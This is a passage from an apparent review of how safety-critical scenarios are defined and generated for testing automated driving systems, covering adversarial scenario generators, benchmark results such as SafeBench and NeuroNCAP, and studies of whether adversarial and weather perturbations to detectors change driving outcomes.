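Breitenstein and colleagues make almost the same distinction at the scenario level, but by whether a situation is known to the system rather than whether it is common. They call known and dangerous situations "risky", such as overtaking a cyclist. Unknown and dangerous ones are "anomalous", such as the person who steps out from behind the trailer. Unknown and harmless ones are "novel", such as a level crossing with its gates open. All three count as corner cases, so the scheme includes some familiar scenarios and some safe ones. Schmidt and colleagues accept the novel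 and anomalous kinds but set the risky kind apart, because its difficulty lies in how the car should behave rather than in gaps in the data.

A test set of only rare scenarios could miss a large share of the harm. In an invented example, an automated car turns left across traffic every 10 miles and crashes in one such turn in a million. It also meets a sofa on the road every 100,000 miles and hits one sofa in a hundred. Each scenario causes one crash every 10 million miles. An encounter with a sofa is 10,000 times as likely to end in a crash as a left turn, so it makes an efficient test, but a developer who tests only sofas will miss the left-turn crashes, which are half of the total.

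Supporters of the view can fairly reply that a detector that has never seen such a costume may not recognise the person inside, even though a human driver would do so at once. If the person then steps off the kerb, the unusual but harmless sight becomes dangerous for that car. Unfamiliarity therefore works much like one of ISO's risk factors for a learned system, though it is mostly absent from ISO's own analysis of the scenario space.

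The opposite error, missing a danger in a familiar scene, is harder for supporters to answer. A row of parked cars is ordinary input for any perception model, but a careful driver slows down because a child may be standing behind one of them. Software that detects only unfamiliar images would give no warning until the child appeared. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that the current image in such a case may contain nothing unfamiliar, and that the car has to infer the danger from earlier images or general knowledge, which they leave to future work.

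One way round the problem is to assess danger separately. The earliest definition of a corner case in automated driving, by Bolte and colleagues, already required "a non-predictable relevant object/class in a relevant location". Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues (2023), in *What Does Really Count?*, try to measure that relevance. They work with software that assigns every pixel of an image to a class, such as person, car or road. The usual score for a class divides the number of correct pixels by the total of correct and wrong ones. They multiply each wrong pixel by a weight w:

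score = correct / (correct + sum of w over the wrong pixels).

An error with a higher weight lowers the score more. The weight is an average of several criteria. Some concern danger, such as a short time-to-collision or a serious mistake like mistaking a person for part of the road. Others concern how unusual the case is, such as a class appearing where it is seldom seen in the training images.

Because the weight is an average, a very unusual but harmless error can count as much as a common and dangerous one. CODA's rule avoids this by requiring both risk and novelty, so it would leave out both the person in the costume who stays on the pavement and an ordinary car that approaches during a left turn.

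## The view that a critical scenario is one the system fails

Many programs that generate test scenarios run the system under test in a simulated scenario and count the scenario as critical if the system crashes or breaks a traffic rule. They don't use novelty or risk factors to decide. By this definition, a car that avoids a wrong-way driver on a motorway has not faced a critical scenario, but one that gets a routine left turn wrong has.

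Defining a critical scenario as one the system fails suits testing, because the purpose of testing is to find failures. If an ADS fails in one scenario in 10,000, a team that picks scenarios at random needs about 10,000 simulations for each failure it finds. A program that searches for failures may need far fewer, and each failure gives the developer something specific to repair. The search doesn't start from a theory of what is dangerous, so it can also find weaknesses specific to one ADS that engineers may miss if they reason from physical causes or study human drivers.

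The drawback of this view is that whether a scenario is critical depends on the system being tested. Suppose two automated cars, in separate tests, drive at 50 km/h towards the pedestrian who steps out 30 metres ahead and stops in the car's path. Both brake at 6 m/s², but the first car responds after 0.5 seconds and the second after 1.5 seconds. The first stops within 23 metres. The second would need 37 metres, so it hits her at about 33 km/h. The scenario is critical only for the second car, although the road, the pedestrian and the sun are the same in both tests.

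### A formal definition

Ding and colleagues express the aim of safety-critical scenario generation as an optimisation problem:

θ̂ = arg max E[g(F(x))], with x drawn from p_θ.

Here x is a scenario, and p_θ is a generator that produces scenarios with probabilities controlled by the settings θ. For a cut-in, θ might include the typical gap and the typical difference in speed. F is the automated driving system, which responds to the scenario with steering and braking commands, and g scores how dangerous the result is. E is the average over many scenarios. The software adjusts θ until the average score is as high as possible.

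If g is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, the average is the share of generated scenarios in which the system crashes, so a critical scenario under this formula is one the system fails. If g is a graded score such as time-to-collision, the formula would return the most dangerous scenarios available, even for a car that handled all of them safely.

In a later manuscript of the same survey, Ding and colleagues write the score as g(F, x) instead of g(F(x)), which makes explicit that the score depends on both the system and the scenario. In the first version, g takes only the system's commands as input, but the same braking that avoids a crash when it starts 40 metres from an obstacle causes one when it starts at 20 metres.

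The number of critical scenarios also depends on which failures a tester counts. Xu and colleagues, who built the SafeBench platform, scored driving programs on ten measures, including collisions and running red lights. The program trained with the learning method PPO had a collision rate of 0.60, compared with 0.83 for the one trained with SAC and 0.78 for the one trained with TD3, but it ran more red lights than either. A tester who counted only collisions would therefore find fewer critical scenarios for PPO than for the other two, but might find more by counting only red-light violations.

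### Three families of generator

Ding and colleagues' three families are data-driven, knowledge-based and adversarial methods, and they differ in how much they use F.

A data-driven generator learns from recordings, usually by maximising the sum of log p_θ(x) over them, which makes the recorded scenarios as probable as possible under the model. This objective does not include F, so what the generator learns does not depend on the system that will be tested on its scenarios. The simplest methods replay a recording or change it at random. Others learn a compressed representation of traffic, pick a point in it between a normal encounter and a collision, and turn that point into a new scenario. *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (2025) describes a more directed method that uses recorded drives researchers had altered to end in collisions. The user chooses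 one of five collision types and the time until impact. The software predicts how the two vehicles will be positioned at impact, then works out the other vehicle's path.

In the knowledge-based family, an expert can write the scenario by hand, or software can search for the most dangerous scenario that satisfies a set of constraints:

maximise g(F(x)) subject to K(x) ≥ 0.

K encodes the knowledge, for example that vehicles can't overlap and must face the direction of their lane. Some methods in this family also leave out F. They move the surrounding vehicles to shrink the area the ego vehicle could drive into, assuming that less room means more danger for any driver.

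Only adversarial generators always depend on the system under test, which researchers call the victim. They run the victim in each candidate scenario and use the result to make the next one harder for it. So although Ding and colleagues include F in their general definition, two of their three families contain methods that never use it.

Researchers often combine these families of methods. Ding and colleagues recommend using data-driven and adversarial methods together to search broadly for weaknesses. *KG-ASG* (2026) uses structured knowledge about real collisions to guide an adversarial search. Its review of earlier work covers how each study defines criticality, which suggests that researchers in 2026 still could not assume a shared definition.

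### Training a vehicle to cause failures

Li and colleagues describe the adversarial method in terms of a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made one step at a time. It has four parts:

- The state s contains what the driver can use at that moment, such as camera images, navigation instructions and the vehicle's speed.
- The action a is a command to steer, accelerate or brake.
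- The reward R is a number that scores the action taken in that state.
- The transition function f gives the next state.

A driving program follows a policy π, which selects an action for each state. Normal training looks for a policy with the highest expected total reward,

J(π, f; θ) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T)].

The adversarial method leaves the ego vehicle's policy unchanged and looks for settings θ of the surrounding traffic that make J as low as possible. If θ controls another car, training might proceed as follows:

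1. The simulator runs an encounter between the ego vehicle and the other car.
2. The software scores each of the other car's actions by how much it helped to endanger the ego vehicle.
3. A learning algorithm makes the successful actions more likely and the others less likely.
4. The simulator runs the encounter again with the revised policy, and the cycle repeats.

For step 3, Li and colleagues give the example of REINFORCE, an algorithm that changes the probability of each action in proportion to its score. It needs only the results of the encounters, not knowledge of how the ego vehicle works internally.

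The score also includes terms that keep adversarial vehicles on the road and apart from one another. In one cost function that Li and colleagues describe, the designer sets the weight of these two terms relative to a third, which falls as the adversary approaches the ego vehicle.

In their own tests, Li and colleagues use a different function, which directs the adversary to a point where its path could conflict with the ego vehicle's:

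cost = d_t − d_{t−1} − 15 r_col − 15 r_fin.

The adversary's distance to that point is d_t now and d_{t−1} one step earlier, so moving a metre closer lowers the cost by 1. If the adversary hits a third vehicle, r_col is −1 and the cost rises by 15. If it comes within 2 metres of the point, r_fin is 1 and the cost falls by 15. Each term is otherwise zero. Li and colleagues call the expression a reward, but its signs make sense only if the adversary tries to minimise it. No term refers to a crash with the ego vehicle. The adversary creates the conflict, and the ego vehicle's response helps determine whether they collide. The expression also does not ensure that the conflict is realistic or that a good driver could escape it.

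Ding and colleagues also describe adversarial methods that set only the starting conditions, such as a cyclist's initial position and speed. These methods have few values to search, but the cyclist can't adapt if the car does something unexpected.

### Eight scenarios and three drivers

Li and colleagues tested three driving programs in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The programs were trained by trial and error with the PPO, SAC and TD3 methods. The tests used SafeBench's versions of the eight pre-crash situations, with four routes for each. A script triggered the dangerous behaviour of a pedestrian or vehicle once the ego vehicle came within a set distance.

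The table gives the share of routes on which each program crashed.

| Scenario | PPO | SAC | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight obstacle | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Turning obstacle | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Lane changing | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Vehicle passing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Red-light running | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unprotected left turn | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Object crossing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

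PPO looks much the safest on average, but the results for each scenario matter more for the definition. PPO crashed only in lane changing and vehicle passing, while SAC crashed only in five other scenarios. If a critical scenario is one that the system fails, PPO and SAC have no critical scenarios in common. In each of the eight scenarios, at least one of the three programs failed, but never all three.

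PPO completed the whole route in all six scenarios where it did not crash, and SAC did the same in all three of its crash-free scenarios, so neither program avoided crashes by standing still.

Four routes per scenario is a very small sample. Even if Li and colleagues had chosen them at random from all possible routes, four crashes out of four would be compatible with a true crash rate of about 40%. But in seven of the eight scenarios, either PPO or SAC crashed on every route and the other crashed on none. The choice of routes is unlikely to explain all seven. It is less clear that the learning methods explain the pattern, because another program trained with PPO from a different random start might fail in different places. The table is therefore better evidence about these three programs than about PPO, SAC and TD3 in general.

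Li and colleagues then added an adversarial vehicle. They used 70 scenarios in the simulated town Town02 and 80 in Town05. The ego vehicle was either the PPO driver or CARLA's Autopilot, a program that follows fixed rules. Autopilot also controlled the surrounding traffic in the ordinary condition.

| Ego vehicle | Surrounding traffic | Collision rate, Town02 | Collision rate, Town05 |
|---|---|---|---|
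| Autopilot | Ordinary | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Autopilot | Adversarial | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| PPO | Ordinary | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| PPO | Adversarial | 0.81 | 0.59 |

(The text of the paper gives the last figure as 56%, but its table has 0.59.)

The adversary raised PPO's collision rate by 47 percentage points in Town02 and 48 in Town05, but raised Autopilot's by only 16 and 21. The same kind of attack therefore caused more than twice as many additional failures for PPO as for Autopilot.

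PPO also crashed in about a third of the ordinary scenarios in Town02, twice the rate at which Autopilot crashed there under attack. On the failure view, the scenarios where PPO crashed are critical for it, although nobody designed them to be dangerous. Identifying them helps anyone who has to repair PPO, but it reveals more about PPO than about the traffic. By this definition, the number of critical scenarios depends on the driver, from many on almost any trip with a bad enough driver to none with a perfect one.

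These results come from simulator tests of research software unfit for public roads. They are good evidence that two driving systems can fail in different scenarios, but they don't establish how much the failures of two commercial systems would overlap.

### Keeping only what several drivers fail

Requiring several systems to fail makes the definition less dependent on any one of them. Xu and colleagues did this when they assembled SafeBench in 2022. They started from the same eight situations, designed ten routes for each and applied four generators, which gave 3,140 scenarios. They then ran every scenario with four driving programs and kept the 2,352 in which at least two programs collided.

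The share that survived this selection gives a measure of how well each generator's scenarios transfer between drivers.

| Generator | Family | Share of scenarios kept |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-to-collide | Adversarial | 60% |
| AdvSim | Adversarial | 73% |
| Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | Knowledge-based | 82% |
| Carla Scenario Generator | Knowledge-based | 86% |

Despite its name, Adversarial Trajectory Optimization counts as knowledge-based here because explicit constraints guide its search. The Carla Scenario Generator, which transferred best, uses rules and tries values from a grid. Learning-to-collide, which transferred worst, trained its attacks against one SAC driver. Four generators provide only weak evidence, but the results fit the expectation that a search aimed at one driver finds that driver's peculiarities.

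Ding and colleagues use an example to show why a scenario that makes one automated vehicle fail may not make another fail. Suppose software trains an attacking car to hit a particular automated vehicle by reacting to it step by step. If testers substitute another automated vehicle that takes a different path, the attacking car faces a situation it never met in training and probably misses. Ding and colleagues suggest that the attacking car should learn a more general plan, such as emerging suddenly from behind another vehicle, which gives any driver little time to react.

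However, Xu and colleagues selected the scenarios with the same four kinds of driving program that they then evaluated. Every selected scenario had already made at least two of the four crash, so their average collision rate had to be at least 50% if they drove the same way when tested again. The high rates for SAC, TD3 and PPO are therefore partly a result of the selection. A fair measure of how dangerous the scenarios are would need programs that were not used to select them.

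In the version that Xu and colleagues used for selection, all four drivers also received only the same four pieces of information: distance from the next point on the route, speed, rate of turning and a signal for a vehicle in front. None of these would reveal a car approaching from the side. Several drivers may have failed some scenarios because they all lacked the same information, and a driver with a camera might have passed.

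Results from one test campaign may also not carry over to another. Vehicle passing was the hardest of SafeBench's eight situations, with more than 90% of its scenarios ending in a collision on average. In Li and colleagues' tests of the same situation, SAC and TD3 never crashed. The programs and the exact behaviour of the other vehicles may have differed, but vehicle passing is clearly not critical for every driver.

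### Results with stronger driving models

Recent work has generated scenarios designed to cause failures in end-to-end planners, which turn camera images into a planned path. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) did this for two such planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*.

An adversarial search takes a lot of computation when the planner needs images, because the software has to render new camera views after every change. One short scene takes about 1.4 hours on a graphics processor, and an attack may need around sixty attempts. Seyam and colleagues therefore attacked a copy of the part of the planner that chooses the path, and fed it the exact positions of vehicles and lanes instead of images. The software could then calculate how each small change in the attacking car's steering or acceleration would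 affect the danger. A second procedure preserved attacks with different timings and angles of approach, so that the search did not keep finding the same crash. They rendered only the final 50 scenes for each planner.

The two planners had different weaknesses. The attacks on DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins and almost never head-on. Those on SparseDrive were a wider mix of cut-ins, head-on threats and vehicles that braked in front.

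The stand-in was an imperfect substitute for the real planners. When Seyam and colleagues ran those planners in the rendered scenes, SparseDrive collided in 32 of its 50 and DiffusionDrive in 26. On the failure view, the remaining scenes were strictly not critical, even though software had designed them to make each planner crash. Seyam and colleagues kept them for training because each included a safe escape path that the planner could learn.

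They then retrained each planner on its own scenes and on the other's, and measured collisions on NeuroNCAP, a separate set of realistic simulated tests with stationary, oncoming and crossing vehicles.

| Scenes used for retraining | SparseDrive collision rate | DiffusionDrive collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Generated against SparseDrive | 12.2% | 30.8% |
| Generated against DiffusionDrive | 15.7% | 19.2% |

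Each planner improved most when trained on scenes aimed at itself, but the advantage was much larger for DiffusionDrive. It gained 18.3 points from its own scenes and 6.7 from SparseDrive's, whereas SparseDrive gained 15.8 from its own and 12.3 from DiffusionDrive's. Seyam and colleagues conclude that safety-critical training data is specific to the planner, which is reasonable for DiffusionDrive but too strong for SparseDrive. The experiment also measures how useful the scenes are for training, which is only indirect evidence about which scenes each planner fails. Running each planner in the other's 50 scenes would test that more directly.

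*Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) reports a similar limitation in a generator that creates the opening arrangement of traffic. After refinement through reinforcement learning, the generator mainly found the weaknesses of one driving policy, and the results did not transfer to policies it had not been trained against.

In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) build scenarios without targeting any particular planner. They take a recorded drive and add a vehicle that would hit the car if the car continued along its recorded path, but that the car could avoid by steering or braking. Whether a scenario qualifies therefore depends on what the original driver did, so every planner can be tested on the same set. After SparseDrive was retrained on 100 such scenarios, its collision rate on NeuroNCAP fell from 52.7% to 28.2%, while another planner, UniAD,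 improved only modestly. The SparseDrive result is probably somewhat inflated, because Theocharous and colleagues chose the training checkpoint that performed best in simulated driving.

Their starting rate for SparseDrive is also nearly twice the 28.0% that Seyam and colleagues measured on the benchmark of the same name. Different settings may explain the gap. Since the same planner can have different failure rates on benchmarks with the same name, readers can't directly compare the improvements in the two papers.

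*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) gives results for scenarios in which the planner could avoid a crash. It defines a failure as leaving the drivable area or having an at-fault collision. Diffusion Planner failed in 13% of the generated versions of CommonRoad scenarios and 3% of the originals. In another set of tests, its failure rate rose by 50 percentage points in turning scenarios and 20 in crossing scenarios. The failure rate of a second planner, Flow Planner, rose by 11 points when the vehicle in front braked.

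These figures suggest different weaknesses, but the turning result is based on four scenarios, and its 95% interval runs from 0 to 100 points. The tests also ran each of these two planners four times in every scenario. A planner that uses random numbers can crash in one run and pass the next with no change to its software. For such a system, failing a scenario has to mean failing it with some probability, and someone must choose how high that probability has to be for the scenario to count as critical.

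### When the software changes

If a scenario is critical only because a system fails it, it can stop being critical after a software update. In Seyam and colleagues' experiment, SparseDrive's collision rate on NeuroNCAP fell from 28.0% to 12.2% after retraining. On the failure view, the tests in which SparseDrive no longer crashed stopped being safety-critical for it, although they contained the same vehicles on the same roads.

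This makes the term awkward for tracking progress. In the earlier example of 10,000 simulated scenarios, an update reduced the number of collisions from 20 to 10. A team that defines critical scenarios as those in which the system collides would report 20 critical scenarios before the update and 10 after. Its collision rate in critical scenarios would be 100% both times, by definition, so only the number of critical scenarios would show the improvement.

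The ten scenarios that the new version passes are also worth keeping, because engineers repeat old tests to catch faults that a later update might bring back. They need a name for scenarios that matter even when the current system handles them. Regulators need one too, because they cannot require a manufacturer to pass a set of tests defined as the ones its system fails.

Supporters of the failure view can reply that a fixed set of scenarios becomes too easy as developers repair the faults it reveals. Riedmaier and colleagues give a similar warning about small sets of standard scenarios, and Ding and colleagues warn that a system can overfit if the test scenarios are very similar. A generator that targets the latest version of the system keeps searching for remaining faults.

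Seyam and colleagues' results partly support this reply. The team also retrained the planners on scripted scenes with stationary and oncoming vehicles, which match two of NeuroNCAP's three categories. This lowered DiffusionDrive's collision rate only from 37.5% to 34.3%, while training on scenes aimed at its own weaknesses lowered it to 19.2%. Part of the difference came from the escape paths used as training examples, since a better set for the scripted scenes lowered the rate to 30.8%. Even so, the scripted scenes left out much of what DiffusionDrive needed to learn.

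A scenario generator that adapts to each software version makes the versions hard to compare. Suppose the old and new versions each crash in 30% of the scenarios generated against them. The new version may be no safer, or it may be much safer but have faced harder scenarios. To find out, engineers have to run both versions on both sets, so they need to keep the old scenarios even after the system has stopped failing them.

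## Does a perception error count if the driving is unaffected?

Suppose low sun hides the pedestrian from the camera for a tenth of a second, so the detector briefly misses her, but the car still stops in time. Li and colleagues would list the scenario as a static case, and ISO would call it critical because glare raises risk. On the near-miss view, only the distance and speeds matter. On the failure view, the scenario counts if the engineers were testing the detector, but not if they were testing the car's driving as a whole.

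Li and colleagues accept that perception errors can be harmless. They give the example of a car that overlooks a vehicle in the lane to its left, or mistakes it for a pedestrian, and drives on correctly. But they ran their static cases only on detectors, so they could not measure how often such errors change the driving. Other researchers, some before Li and colleagues, have looked for effects beyond the detector in simulated cars, commercial cars and one research car.

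### Adversarial inputs

The clearest examples of perception errors come from adversarial inputs. In a digital attack, the attacker chooses the change δ to an image x by solving this problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here f is the neural network, y is the correct answer, L grows as the network's answer gets worse, and ε limits the size of the change. A change that is tiny in every pixel can still mislead the network, because it combines a very large number of pixel values and an attacker can choose changes whose effects add up.

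Li and colleagues let each pixel value change by at most 5 (ε = 5). They don't state the scale, but the limit makes sense only if pixel values run from 0 to 255. In that case no value changes by more than about 2% of that range, which a person would hardly notice.

A physical attack doesn't have to be hidden, and anyone can see the printed patch or painted texture. To make the attack work in more than one photograph, attackers look for a pattern that works well on average over many simulated sizes, angles and lighting conditions.

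Physical attacks impair detection partly just by covering the object. Li and colleagues tested such attacks on cars in the CARLA simulator and measured average precision, a score that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. In one simulated town, the detector YOLOv5 scored 99.8 out of 100 on unaltered cars. A patch with a random pattern lowered this to 24.3, and a patch designed to fool the detector lowered it to 16.5, so the random patch produced about nine-tenths of the designed patch's drop. In another town it produced about two-thirds. The design mattered much more for textures wrapped around the whole car. A random texture lowered the score only to 98.2, while two designed textures lowered it to 56.2 and 62.5.

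### Simulated weather and sensor noise

Engineers simulate natural shifts by altering recorded data. For a camera, software can brighten the image, blur it, add random noise or draw rain and snow over it. For lidar, it can remove some of the measured points and add false ones.

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, use a simple formula for fog, rain and snow. The probability that a lidar point at distance d survives is

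P(d) = e^(−αd),

where a larger α means worse weather. If α is 0.02 per metre, 82% of points survive at 10 metres but only 37% at 50 metres. The software also adds false points near the sensor to imitate reflections from droplets or flakes. More detailed physical models exist, but one model of snowfall took about 35 seconds to process each lidar scan, and a moving car needs the result within a fifth of a second.

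Two programs that simulate the same weather can give very different results. Lambertenghi and colleagues counted how many of the objects detected in clean lidar data were still detected after they added a disturbance. With three simulations of fog, the averages were 95%, 88% and 77%. One simulation of snow left 35% of the detections and another left 89%. A detector's failure in simulated snow may therefore be due as much to the simulation as to the detector.

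### What the detector tests found

Li and colleagues applied digital attacks and simulated shifts to nuScenes, a collection of about 1,000 recorded drives. They tested two detectors, FCOS3D and PGD-Det, which estimate the 3D positions of objects from camera images. The table gives mean average precision, which is average precision averaged over object types.

| Condition | FCOS3D | PGD-Det |
|---|---|---|
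| No disturbance | 29.8 | 31.7 |
| Attack in one step (FGSM) | 8.3 | 8.8 |
| Attack in ten steps (PGD) | 3.9 | 19.6 |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Snow | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Motion blur | 9.3 | 8.2 |
| Rain | 17.0 | 18.2 |
| Fog | 18.0 | 17.5 |
| Sunlight | 27.3 | 30.7 |

Both detectors lost most of their accuracy in several conditions that involve no attacker. For FCOS3D, simulated snow reduced accuracy more than any of the three attacks did. This supports Li and colleagues' decision to test natural shifts as well as attacks, since testing only attacks would have missed some of the largest drops.

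The most dangerous kinds of weather are harder to identify, because Li and colleagues chose the strength of each disturbance at random from five levels. FCOS3D's score of 18.0 in fog could mean that it works fairly well at every strength, or that it works normally in thin fog and finds almost nothing in thick fog. A car using the detector would need different limits on where it may drive in each case. Separate results for each strength would show which is true.

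The strengths also have no common unit. Strength 3 in snow may not match strength 3 in sunlight, either physically or in how often drivers encounter it, so sunlight may have had a mild effect only because the simulated sunlight was mild. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), which used both simulated and real driving conditions, found that fog and low sun affected perception most. The effect also increased with distance to the object, which matters because a fast car has to detect objects far ahead.

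The drops in score may also be inexact. Li and colleagues say that their results for natural shifts cover only cars, but the scores without disturbance are the same as in the attack tests, which cover ten types of object. The drops may therefore compare a score for ten types with weather scores for cars alone.

Even a perfect version of this test would not account for where an object is or how long the detector misses it. The score gives a parked car on the far side of the road the same weight as one directly ahead. It also treats each image separately, so a detector that misses an object in every second image can get the same score as one that misses it for five seconds without a break. A car can probably cope with the first detector much better than with the second.

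### From a perception error to harm

According to Zhang and colleagues, a triggering condition can lead to a hazard, and a hazard to harm, but neither step is certain. If glare causes a perception error, later stages may correct it by tracking objects over time or by using other sensors. If they don't, the resulting hazard leads to harm only when the traffic situation leaves too little room. At lower levels of automation, the driver may also step in.

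On this analysis, a static case supplies the triggering condition and a dynamic case supplies the traffic situation. The danger comes from the combination, so neither type of test shows it alone. Zhang and colleagues' definition of a search for critical scenarios reflects this by including methods that look for triggering conditions, dangerous traffic situations or combinations of the two.

In the pedestrian example, the car travels at 50 km/h (v = 13.9 m/s), and the pedestrian stops in its path d = 30 metres ahead. On a dry road the car can brake at a = 7 m/s².

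1. The braking distance is v² / (2a), or 13.8 metres.
2. This leaves 16.2 metres, which the car covers in 1.17 seconds. It must start to brake within that time.
3. The ADS normally needs 0.5 seconds to detect her and respond, which leaves 0.67 seconds to spare.

Braking can therefore no longer prevent a crash if glare delays detection by more than 0.67 seconds, or about 13 images in a row for a camera that takes 20 images per second. A single missed image delays detection by 0.05 seconds, which doesn't change the outcome. If glare delays detection by a full second, the car hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h.

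The general formula for the time to spare is

t = (d − v² / (2a)) / v − 0.5 s.

The table changes one fact about the traffic or the road at a time.

| Situation | Detection time the car can lose |
|---|---|
| As described | 0.67 s |
| The pedestrian is 60 m ahead | 2.8 s |
| The car travels at 30 km/h | 2.5 s |
| A slippery road limits braking to 3.9 m/s² | None, because the car hits her even without glare |
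| The pedestrian keeps walking and clears the path | Any amount |

One second of glare causes a crash in the first situation and is harmless in the second, third and fifth. In the fourth, on the slippery road, it raises the impact speed from about 13 km/h to about 40 km/h. The perception error is identical in all five, so a test of the detector would give the same result in each.

The analysis fits missed objects better than some other errors. If the software detects an obstacle that isn't there, the car may brake hard and endanger the driver behind. If a system steers from camera images, a perception error may make it drive off an empty road. In both cases, the error itself removes the safety margin that the traffic situation had left.

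### Stop signs and pedestrians in simulation

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first papers to test directly whether physical attacks change the driving. It examines patterns that researchers had designed to hide stop signs from detectors.

Wang, Luo and colleagues printed the altered signs at full size, placed them beside a real road and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They measured how often each detector found the sign at each distance. In a simulator, they deleted detections at random to match these rates and passed the rest to software for tracking, planning and control. They tested five combinations of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, with ten runs at each speed.

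The attacks hid the sign in 5% to 71% of images, but the car never drove past the stop line, mainly because of the tracking software. The software starts to track a sign after detecting it in several consecutive images, and stops only after missing it in several consecutive images. In one setting, it took four detections to start and six misses to stop.

The distance at which the detector missed a sign also mattered. At 30 miles per hour, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. At 15 to 20 metres, the detector YOLOv3 still found one of the altered signs in 90% of images. If misses are independent, the probability of six in a row is about one in a million. The attack with the 71% overall success rate succeeded in only 33% of images taken within the distances that matter for stopping.

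Real misses are probably not independent, because a sign looks much the same from one image to the next. Random deletion may therefore make long gaps rarer than on a real road, so the result of zero violations may be too favourable.

Wang, Luo and colleagues next changed the attacks to concentrate on the distances that matter for stopping. The attack just mentioned now hid the sign in 85% of images in that range, up from 33%, and the car drove through the stop sign in every test at 25 miles per hour. Across all the attacks they changed, the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points. Errors that are harmless today may become harmful once an attacker considers the whole vehicle.

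Wang, Luo and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the earlier attacks have no system-level effect. Their own additional tests do not support such a broad claim. At 35 miles per hour with gentle braking (3.4 m/s²), one of these attacks caused violations in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. With the same sign and detector, it caused none when the car braked harder, at 6 m/s².

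They also tested an earlier attack that uses a patterned T-shirt to hide a pedestrian. The table gives the share of runs in which the original version led to a collision.

| Speed | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 mph | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 35 mph | 100% | 80% | 60% |

The average is 47%. As in the calculation for glare, a faster car has less time to recover from the same kind of error. Some attacks therefore do change the driving, especially at higher speeds, but a high rate of detection errors does not establish that an attack will.

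### Traffic signs and commercial cars

The same research group then tested attacks on four commercially available car models from best-selling brands in the United States (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*). They did not know how the cars' recognition software worked, so they designed the patterns on publicly available detectors and tested whether the patterns also worked on the cars. The targets were stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs.

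Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, public detector and car, 28 had no effect. The other two give an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. Despite this low overall rate, Wang, Xie and colleagues found that an attack could succeed every time against a particular function of a particular car.

They trace much of the difference to a design they call spatial memorization. Once a car detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until it has passed the sign, whereas ordinary object tracking typically drops an object less than three seconds after last detecting it. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while a false sign needs to fool the car only once.

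As a simplified example, suppose the car has 20 independent chances to detect a sign and remembers it after one detection. A pattern that hides the sign 90% of the time has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of hiding it all 20 times. A false sign that the car detects only 10% of the time has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of being detected at least once. Memory therefore corrects missed detections but makes false ones more damaging. When Wang, Xie and colleagues included memory in their measure of success, some attacks with reported success rates of about 50% to 90% succeeded 6.6% of the time or less.

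This kind of memory helps with signs because they do not move. It is much less useful for a pedestrian, who may be at the kerb when the glare begins and in the road when it ends. The tests measured whether the car recognised and displayed the sign, not whether it stopped or slowed down. They are strong evidence that results on research detectors may not transfer to commercial software, but they do not show what a commercial car would do at a junction with a hidden stop sign.

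### End-to-end driving models

The separate stages that Zhang and colleagues analyze are harder to identify in an end-to-end model, which may have no distinct tracker to correct a missed detection. Testers can still disturb the images and measure how the model drives.

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tests how attacks on cameras affect the driving of two models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. The simulated attacks are blur from sound waves that disturb a camera's stabiliser, coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference, and digital changes that create ghost objects. The other sensors keep working. The main measure is a driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each collision or traffic violation.

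Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser 74. Blurring every image reduced the scores to 0.1 and 1.5. When Sahu and colleagues blurred only one image in eleven, or about two per second, Transfuser still fell to 36, while Interfuser scored 70. They attribute Interfuser's generally smaller losses to a safety controller that restricts its driving commands. The controller is another later stage that limits the effect of an error, though its caution made Interfuser run out of time even without an attack.

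The other attacks gave irregular results. Under medium-strength interference, Transfuser scored 100 when the attack affected every fourth image but 22 when it affected only every eleventh. Interfuser scored 100 under several attacks, higher than its score without any. All the tests used a single 1,130-metre route, and one collision with another vehicle reduces a score from 100 to 60. The large effect of continuous blur is convincing, but many of the smaller differences could result from where a car happened to be when the disturbance occurred.

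Random noise has also affected newer planners less than it affected Li and colleagues' detectors. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), DiffusionDrive's overall score on the NAVSIM benchmark fell from 88.0 to 78.1 under Gaussian noise at the highest of five strengths. Its score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell from 99.2 to 90.4. FCOS3D, by comparison, lost about seven-eighths of its precision under Gaussian noise of random strength. The models, data and noise differ, so the drops are only roughly comparable, but a fall of nearly nine points in the collision score is still serious.

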